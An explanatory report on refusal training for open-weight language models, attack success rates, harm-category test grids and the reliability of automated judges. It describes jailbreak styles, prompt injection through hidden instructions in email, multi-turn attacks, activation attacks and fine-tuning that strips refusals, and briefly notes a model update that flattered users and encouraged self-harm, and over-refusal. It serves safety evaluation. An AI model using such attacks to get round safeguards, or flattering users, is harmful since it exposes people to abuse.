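# Safety-tuning open-weight models before release: attack success rates, red-team categories and the limits of refusal training

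## What open weights, refusal training and attack success rate are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before publishing a model, the developer usually trains it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Red-teamers, who may be people or programs, then try to make the model produce what the developer forbids. The share of their attempts that work is the attack success rate, or ASR. The developer trains the model further and the red-teamers try again until the rate is below the developer's limit for release.

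Developers do much the same for models that they keep on their own servers. But after a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who has them can alter the model, and the red-teamers usually measured the low ASR before anyone had done so.

### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The weights and a few other learned numbers, together called parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. According to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026), Reflection AI's Beam, published in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters, and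 Meta's Muse Spark Open, released a day earlier, has 816 billion. Smaller models run on modest hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the company's two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters, and its file of about 61 gigabytes fits on one high-end graphics processor. The smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

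Publishing the weights means publishing that file. Developers often keep the training data and training code to themselves, which is why the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". The file alone is still very useful to other people, who can run the model without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to a language that the developer neglected, or study how it works.

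A model gets its weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This stage takes the most computation. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model on trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but has not yet learned when to refuse a request.

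Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It takes less computation than pretraining but more human labour. Refusal training happens at this stage, after the model has acquired most of its core knowledge in pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have found it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with some hazardous biology. Refusal training mostly affects whether the model will share what gets past the filter, and much less whether the model knows it.

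### Three ways to train refusals

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on written examples. The developer collects requests and pairs each with the desired answer. For example, it might pair a request for help burgling a particular house with a refusal, and a question about how burglars usually get in with useful advice on locks. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the written answer. The helpful answers matter as much as the refusals, because a model trained only on refusals starts to decline harmless requests too (over-refusal). One weakness of the method is that the examples contain only good answers, mostly not written by the model, so they don't train it against the particular bad answers it tends to give.

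Preference optimisation supplies some of that signal. Each request now comes with two answers, one marked as better, and training widens the gap between them. In the common version called direct preference optimisation, the quantity that training pushes up for each pair is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{better})}{p_0(\text{better})}-\log\frac{p(\text{worse})}{p_0(\text{worse})}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training and $p_0$ its probability under the model as it stood at the start. Pairs that training has already pulled well apart count for little, so the effort goes to the rest. For a harmful request the developer marks the refusal as better. For a harmless one it marks the helpful answer as better, which works directly against over-refusal.

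In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from people's ratings of the model's outputs. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that these ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong, and the model still learns from them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the developer's written safety policy and reasons about it before answering. The method uses both supervised examples and reinforcement learning, a common combination.

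Whichever method the developer picks, the result is a somewhat different set of numbers in the same file.

### What a hosted model has that a published one lacks

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a partner company controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Refusal training is one of several protections for such a model. One filter can check the request before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also log what each account does and close accounts. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Anthropic had banned accounts on Claude, its hosted model, over use that could support work on biological weapons. If the model is faulty, the company can replace it for everyone at once. In 2025, OpenAI went back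 to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

A developer loses nearly all of this control once it publishes the weights. It can ship filters with them, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but they call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The filter is a separate program, so a user who runs the model at home can choose not to run it. The developer also has no accounts to close or logs to read. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

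The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take back an old version. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, whereas an open-weight model is a file that others can copy and nobody can recall. Websites that host models can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a real obstacle for casual users, though a motivated person can get the file from someone who saved it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

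So the developer has to rely on safeguards inside the weights. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, observes that a user cannot easily separate such safeguards from the model. That is true of someone who only runs the model, and it is why refusal training is worth doing at all for open weights. The safeguards protect much less against someone who changes the weights, because a little further training removes the refusals.

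OpenAI warned that some businesses building on gpt-oss would need to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted products. It called its safety document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems that use the model.

### Attack success rate

The basic formula is a fraction:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{attempts that produced forbidden output}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

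Suppose that red-teamers make 400 attempts and get forbidden output in 12 of them. The attack success rate (ASR) is 12/400, or 3%. The judge who decides which attempts succeeded may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the choice can change the ASR considerably. An average can also hide a weak spot. If 10 of the 12 successes came from 50 attempts on a single subject, the ASR is 20% for that subject and about 0.6% for everything else. Developers therefore report results by harm category, a class of forbidden output such as help with weapons.

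Some developers publish the share of answers that were *not* unsafe, which is 100% minus the ASR. When OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model with known jailbreaks, it reported that 97.9% of answers on non-violent crime were not unsafe, an ASR of 2.1%. The ASR for abuse, disinformation and hate was 0.7%.

An ASR describes how a model responds to a particular set of attempts, and it can change drastically with a different set. The larger gpt-oss model gave no unsafe answers on OpenAI's standard test of plain requests for non-violent illicit help. On a harder set, built to resemble real conversations with many turns, the same model gave unsafe answers in about 31% of cases in the corresponding category. Neither set consisted of jailbreaks, so these are failure rates on forbidden requests rather than ASRs in the strict sense, but they are calculated the same way and also depend on which requests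 are in the set.

The attack success rate also depends on whether an "attempt" means one try or several. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model processes. A developer could report a much lower rate for the same model by counting each try separately.

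### Jailbreaks and tampering

People can get forbidden output from a model that has learned to refuse by jailbreaking it or tampering with it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets this output without changing the model. For instance, people have got chatbots to answer harmful requests by writing the requests as poems. Tampering means changing the weights, or the internal activations (the numbers that pass between units while the model runs), in a way that weakens the safeguards.

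*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early analysis of the subject, separates attacks by the access they require. Creative prompting requires only the ability to send a model queries, so it can be used against both hosted and published models, while unrestricted fine-tuning requires the weights. Some companies do let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too. But a company hosting the model can inspect the training examples and refuse the job, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

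Someone may tamper with a model only to remove its refusals, so that it shares what it already knows, or to teach it something dangerous that it did not know. The second is harder because it takes suitable training data, computing power and expertise, according to the 2023 analysis. Some people also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe as published.

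(A warning about vocabulary: the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses "tampering" for secret interference with a system during its development, such as hidden code. In the literature on open weights the word usually covers what users do to a model after release.)

### The two questions behind the tests

ASR under jailbreaks measures how often the as-shipped model, the one the developer published, gives forbidden help. It is relevant to everyone who uses the model unmodified: people who run it at home, companies that build products on it, and those companies' customers, including any who would misuse the product but can only type prompts into it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, as saying that a third party hosting an open-weight model wants to know that "by default, it has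 reasonable alignment built in".

People with some skill or money can modify an open-weight model in order to misuse it, and people with neither can download a copy that somebody else has modified. Well-meaning fine-tuners may also end up with products that refuse less than they suppose. Refusal rates on the published version are nearly useless for judging what a modified model can do, but for years developers reported little else. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, criticizes earlier open-weight releases because their developers estimated possible harm from how often the released model declined unsafe prompts.

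OpenAI's results on gpt-oss show how much a model's score as released can differ from its score after training for misuse. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained versions of the model for misuse and kept them private. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. A version with additional biology training scored above human experts on the same biology questions, but below them on finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's internal safety group judged that even the modified model stayed below "High", the capability threshold at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards, and the company published the original model's weights.

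## Choosing the harm categories and attack styles to test

A test plan for refusals lists the kinds of forbidden output that red-teamers will try to get, how they will ask, and how many times they will try each combination. A model that readily helps with blackmail can still have an attack success rate of zero if the plan includes no blackmail requests.

### Planning from the harm

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) break each test into five parts: the system, the actor the red team imitates, the actor's techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to show the user a malicious link. The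 weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing, and the impact could be stolen data.

The Microsoft team recommends choosing a harmful impact first, then working back to the ways someone could cause it. Red-teamers who start from a jailbreak may show that it works without learning whether it would help anyone do harm. To find plausible impacts, the team considers what the model can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons, so it may not need testing for expert help with them.

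The developer of an open-weight model mostly doesn't know where people will use it, unlike a company testing its own product. One business may use the model for creative writing and another for summarising patient records, a use that Bullwinkel and colleagues consider much riskier. So the developer can't safely drop a harm category just because it doesn't apply to the developer's own products.

Besides attackers, Microsoft's red-teamers play ordinary users, such as someone who has lost a relative or is thinking about self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when a user has worked to extract it, though most research assumes a deliberate attacker. A test plan for open weights needs to cover both kinds of user, as well as someone who downloads the model and changes it.

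### Where the categories come from

Developers can draw categories from law, their own usage policies, lists published by others and their own threat modelling, which involves working backward from impacts, as just described.

Legal categories tend to be broad, and turning them into test requests takes judgement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "cyber offence" and "harmful manipulation" among its risks. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) maps these to AILuminate, a published list of harms, matching cyber offence with violations of privacy and intellectual property, and harmful manipulation with nonviolent crimes. But AILuminate counts hacking as a nonviolent crime, so a developer who followed this mapping could report a result for cyber offence without having asked the model for help with hacking. Laws also differ between countries. Hate speech can be a crime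 in Germany, while the US constitution often protects it.

A usage policy already describes what users may not do, which makes it easier to turn into test requests. To build the benchmark HarmBench, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had a language model condense the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests by hand with the summary as a guide. Such policies also reflect a company's legal concerns, and 100 of HarmBench's 510 requests are for copyrighted material.

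AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the MLCommons working group spent ten weeks on an earlier version of the list of harm categories. It refined the definitions by writing requests for each category, which is a good way to find vague ones. Version 1.0, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate*, has 12 categories, from violent crimes to specialised advice.

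Meta built on the MLCommons list for Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories, including separate ones for elections and for abuse of code interpreters, and developers can rewrite the descriptions. Categories with the same name can have different rules. Llama Guard's standard definition of "specialised advice" covers any answer containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice, while AILuminate accepts such advice if the answer includes a disclaimer. An answer about a drug dose that includes a disclaimer could therefore pass AILuminate but fail Llama Guard.

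For *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted 314 risks from 8 government frameworks (from the EU, the US and China) and 16 company policies, and sorted them into 45 groups.

| List | Source of the categories | Size | Some omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | A working group at MLCommons | 12 categories, 12,000 requests in the official test | Social bias; no separate category for disinformation |
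| HarmBench | Usage policies of four companies | 7 categories, 510 requests | No separate category for self-harm or child sexual exploitation |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 8 government frameworks, 16 company policies | 314 categories, 5,694 requests | Harms that no regulator or company had yet written down |

The last omission comes from a critique, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which also faults AIR-Bench for testing only single exchanges.

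Zeng and colleagues checked three other lists against their 45 groups. HarmBench covered 12, and a benchmark that combined eight earlier datasets covered 32. None of the three included automated decisions about people (such as who gets a loan), non-consensual nudity, or discouraging people from taking part in democracy. These figures measure agreement with regulators and company policies, and a list can have low coverage for good reasons. HarmBench, for example, concentrates on catastrophic risks, which is a sensible emphasis for someone deciding whether to publish weights.

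Finer categories reveal weaknesses that broad ones hide. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many were much more likely to write it about people's occupation or genetic information.

### Harmful text, dangerous ability and severity

Some output is harmful in itself. Under AILuminate's rules, for example, any answer that describes the sexual abuse of a child is unacceptable. An answer about nerve gas may describe the weapon and how people have used it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse making it. The harm from such an answer depends on what the reader can do with it, so testers need the expertise to judge whether the information is correct and whether the reader could easily have found it elsewhere. Microsoft's red team uses language models to recognise hate speech but has relied on human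 specialists in fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

Under AILuminate, a model may share common knowledge that is too general to act on, unless the user shows malicious intent. It may not supply obscure knowledge that would enable a crime, nor assemble available facts into a plan of action. Mazeika and colleagues similarly consider whether a model's help goes beyond what someone could get from a search engine, which they call differential harm. One of their requests includes a photo of a lock and asks the model to identify it and name the tools for opening it. General advice on picking locks is easy to find, but advice on the specific lock in the photo is much harder to find.

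Severity tiers rank harm categories by how bad the result of a successful attack could be. Published lists don't usually provide them. AILuminate separates physical from nonphysical hazards, but its physical group contains both cruelty to animals and nuclear weapons. *HarmProfile* (2026) puts illegal firearms in the same category as chemical and biological weapons. Ghosh and colleagues say their list isn't meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. So the developer has to rank the categories. A simple scheme might put mass casualties and the sexual abuse of children in tier 1, serious harm to individuals in tier 2, and lesser or more easily repaired harm in tier 3.

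Severity also varies within a category. An answer that is harmless to a student writing an essay can be dangerous to someone in a crisis. Microsoft's draft guidelines for testing how chatbots treat users in distress group possible effects by severity. In a study for MLCommons, a mental health laboratory at Stanford graded requests by how strongly they suggested the user was considering suicide.

### Which categories weigh more when the weights are public

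Fraud, harassment, disinformation and child abuse material all get worse with repetition, so they deserve more weight in a test plan for open weights than in one for a hosted service. A company that hosts a model can notice when a user requests 10,000 convincing scam letters and close the account, whereas someone running the model at home can generate them all unobserved.

Help with biological weapons also deserves more weight, because one success could do terrible damage and a developer who discovers the weakness after release can't withdraw the model. The extra weight should go to requests where the model offers more help than a search engine, since that is the help that release makes newly available.

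Other categories can be given less weight. AILuminate treats sexual content and specialised advice as contextual, meaning they are harmful in some settings and acceptable in others. A business that builds a children's tutor on an open-weight model has its own reasons to block sexual content and can add a filter. The developer should still publish results for these categories so that the business knows what it needs to block.

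Adding more requests about nerve gas to a refusal test does little to measure the risk from a capable attacker, who can remove the model's refusals before asking. Refusal tests are much more informative about self-harm, because a person in distress is unlikely to retrain a model before talking to it.

### Five ways of asking

The second half of the plan is the style of attack. The simplest is a plain request, which is also how most casual misuse would begin. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested how the wording of such requests affects compliance. It started with 440 direct commands, ten on each of 44 topics, and added 8,800 more requests by rewording each command in 20 ways, for instance as a question, in slang, with misspellings or in another language. Across more than 50 models, the rewording often changed how readily a model complied.

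A disguised request hides its purpose or gives a false excuse. Some of AILuminate's requests are written as if by a user who knows a little about AI safety and claims, for example, to be a safety researcher, but none are written as if by an expert who studies each refusal and adapts. This is a large omission, because in an early trial for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised its prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated adjustment.

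Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple tricks before methods that use a model's internal calculations to search for a jailbreak. Those methods take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access, so its developer has less reason to leave these methods out of testing.

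In a multi-turn attack, the user builds up to the forbidden request over a conversation. AILuminate and AIR-Bench both test only single exchanges, so a developer who relies on them learns nothing about how the model handles these attacks. The example below counts a whole conversation as one attempt.

Microsoft post-trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, and its red team found that refusals transferred surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team doesn't assume that the result holds for less widely written languages. Translated test requests can also miss local forms of abuse. For Hindi, MLCommons commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, which worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 requests about hate and 1,000 about sex-related crimes.

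A model may also seem safe because it hasn't understood the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues saw this in a pilot test with images, where some open models looked "safe by accident". The same could happen in a language that a model handles poorly, and later fine-tuning to improve that language could remove the accidental protection.

Agentic tasks give the model tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and let it act. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, argue that an agent's weaknesses in behaviour show up only when someone interacts with it as it runs. Chat tests are therefore a poor substitute for testing the running agent. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted attacks from 932 papers into a grid of four targets and six techniques, then checked which cells were covered by three well-known benchmarks, HarmBench and two for agents.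 The three had no cell in common and together covered at most 6 of the 24. These gaps don't all matter equally for open-weight models. For example, one neglected row concerns attacks that overload a service, which are mainly a problem for whoever runs the service.

### A grid of 2,000 attempts

Suppose that a developer chooses eight categories and five styles, with 50 requests in each cell.

| Category | Tier | Plain | Disguised | Several turns | Other languages | Agentic | Total |
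|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Violent crime | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Fraud | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Hate and harassment | 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
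| Election disinformation | 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |

Cyberattacks are in tier 1 here because an attack on a hospital or power grid can endanger many people. Another developer might reasonably rank them lower.

The developer could write 50 basic requests for each category and put each one into all five styles, much as Xie and colleagues did with their rewordings. This makes the styles easy to compare because each is tested on the same subjects, but the 2,000 attempts then contain only 400 different ideas. Agentic versions also take more work than rewording. For example, a request for a scam letter might become a task in which the model has to choose recipients from a simulated address book and send the letter.

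Now suppose that 30 attempts succeed, an overall ASR of 1.5%. Twenty of them are agentic cyberattacks, and the other ten are spread across other categories and styles. The ASR is 8% across all cyberattacks and 5% across all agentic tasks, but 40% for agentic cyberattacks. A developer who reported ASR only by category and by style would miss that 40% rate.

If none of the 50 attempts in a cell succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Splitting the "other languages" cell among five languages leaves only ten requests for each. It therefore makes sense to treat 50 as a minimum and put any extra effort into tier 1.

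### How the grid goes wrong

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed for *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 53 reuse an existing taxonomy. Reusing a list saves work and makes results easier to compare, but the same list can end up in training, filtering and testing. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which proposes a way to train safer models, takes its 12 categories mainly from MLCommons. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) also bases its 13 on the MLCommons list. A developer could train refusals with the first paper's method, filter outputs with Llama Guard 3 Vision and test the result with AILuminate, MLCommons' own benchmark. Good scores would then partly reflect the shared categories, and all three steps could miss a harm that isn't on the MLCommons list.

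Requests borrowed from earlier datasets cover topics unevenly. Xie and colleagues sorted the requests from ten such datasets into their 44 topics and found nearly three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. After they removed duplicates and poor examples, many topics had too few requests left, so they wrote new ones.

Near-duplicates make a test look larger than it is. If 40 of the 50 plain fraud requests ask for a fake email from a bank, the result is mostly about fake bank emails, and 50 failed attacks no longer rule out a success rate much above 6% for fraud in general. Two attack styles in a plan may also be the same attack under different names. Iyer and colleagues found one jailbreak method under 29 names.

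If a model's training included the test requests or close copies of them, it may refuse those and still answer new ones. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of HarmBench's requests for testing and 100 for development, and forbid tuning on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. MLCommons keeps its official requests secret and has a reserve set it can swap in to check whether a model does worse on unfamiliar requests. A developer can also create this problem with its own test set by adding each successful attack to the next round of training and then testing with the same requests again.

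Harms that nobody listed are the hardest to deal with. Microsoft's red team connected a language model to speech software and built a system that could speak with a victim and carry out a scam from start to finish. A benchmark of already recognised harms would not have led them to try this. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) identifies a different gap. It found that the Llama Guard and AILuminate categories it audited concern the model's output. If a child tells a chatbot about abuse at home and the chatbot replies politely but misses the point, the reply may not violate any of those categories.

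One remedy is to let red-teamers work without a list. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) contrasts this approach, in which red-teamers create their own categories and someone organises them afterwards, with the usual one, in which researchers define categories and then find requests to match. A developer can do both by keeping part of the red-teamers' time outside the grid. Anything they find there can become a new row in the next test, but it should stay out of the current ASR because a free search for failures doesn't produce a fixed sample of attempts.

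## Measuring the attack success rate

A test plan such as the 2,000-attempt grid above leaves the developer with many transcripts. To calculate an attack success rate (ASR) from them, someone has to decide what counts as one attempt, which answers count as successes and who judges them. These choices can change the ASR severalfold for the same model.

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt can be a single prompt or a whole conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models both ways in the Cisco study *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 separate prompts, then had another language model play the attacker in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, adapting its messages to the answers it got. Each conversation counted as one attempt.

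| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The models' ranking also changes between the columns. Gemma did slightly worse than Qwen on single prompts and far better in conversations. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Google's emphasis on alignment. But Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with one billion parameters, and may sometimes have been too weak to produce what the attacker asked for.

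The gap between the columns reflects more than the extra turns. The conversations pursued 96 malicious goals, while the single prompts came from a separate collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, wrote the attacks in the conversations and judged whether they had worked. The study reports a two- to tenfold increase, but the figures in its table work out to about 1.7 to 8.5 times.

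### What counts as success

The crudest rule counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. A program searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none. This is fast and takes little compute, but an answer without a refusal can still be useless.

One paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and it printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and read the full answers, they found them mostly empty or incoherent.

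Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores how useful an answer would be to the attacker. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores zero. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for how convincing it is gets (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5.

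Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT and the classifier that Mazeika and colleagues built for HarmBench each overrated them by only 0.01.

Part of the reason is that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on a model already trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of this model's answers. The same happened when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied.

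The developer of an open-weight model has reason to count willing answers even when they are useless. A useless answer does little harm by itself, but it shows that refusal training failed on that request, and someone may later fine-tune the model to be more competent in the subject. Counting only useful answers can give a much lower success rate. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports success rates on six hosted models of 97.6% to 100% under a lenient standard and 66.7% to 78.6% when answers had to give complete operational detail.

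The right standard can also depend on the harm category. Wan and colleagues' rule for human labelling varies with severity. For weapons or hacking, an answer that offers steps toward the goal counts as a successful attack even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer has to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla doesn't count.

### Eight judges on the same answers

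Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model. Classifiers judged the answers in 39 papers, general-purpose language models in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and people in 13. Some papers used more than one kind of judge.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by scoring the same answers with different judges. They used 520 harmful requests to attack two small Llama models, one from 2023 and one from 2024. One attack altered the prompt and the other altered the model's internal activations, producing 2,080 answers. The first author labelled the 1,040 answers from the prompt attack without seeing any automated verdicts, and found 48 successes. The table compares those labels with the verdicts of eight automated judges.

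| Judge | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
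| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The automated attack success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. Wan and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.81 for the yes-or-no judge with criteria and 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation.

A judge can report the same ASR as a human while disagreeing about which attacks succeeded. The human and the 1-to-5 judge both counted 48 successes, but the judge missed 16 of the human's and counted 16 that the human didn't. A developer who used this judge to find weak spots would be misled about a third of them, even though the overall ASR matched the human's.

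The choice of judge also changed which model looked more vulnerable. Llama-2 did under the HarmBench classifier and Llama-3 did under OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels showed little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, nearly all of them misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which scores the answer without the request, flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human had not counted as successes, most of them refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. The difference it found between the models was still statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but significance tests don't account for a judge's systematic errors.

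Moving the cutoff changed the result even with the same judge. The 1-to-5 judge gave an ASR of 4.6% when every score of 3 or more counted as a success, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted, which is the rule some researchers use. Changing the cutoff had much less effect on the 0-to-10 judge's ASR (5.6% to 6.2%) because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 attacks that humans labelled successful, so a person with limited time could find most of them by reading the disputed answers first.

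The attack on internal activations was so effective that the choice of judge hardly affected the conclusion. Its ASRs ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%, and were far higher than the other attack's under every judge. The choice of judge matters most at the low ASRs that developers aim for before release, where a few dozen borderline answers can double or halve the result.

One person assigned the human labels, using a rule she had helped to write. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. The requests were all in English and came from a single dataset.

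### How far to trust a judge

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges against human labels on two sets of answers. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time on the first set. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. Judges that relied on one overall verdict from a language model mostly did worse. The creators of JADES also built the first set, but JADES ranked first on the second as well.

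Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most attacks fail. The second set had 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and 73 were successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but a judge that called every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time. Only 64.7% of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge flagged as successes were real successes.

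*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. The study collected human labels for 6,642 answers from attacks on four open-weight models, then used a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers to test four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people had labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the easy refusals. Mu's first set included refusals, which helps explain the higher scores. A developer's own test will also consist mostly of easy refusals, so the judge's overall accuracy will look good, but the ASR depends heavily on the few hard cases.

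For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were still usually wrong. A person who checks only the disputed answers will miss these errors, so some of the undisputed answers need checking too.

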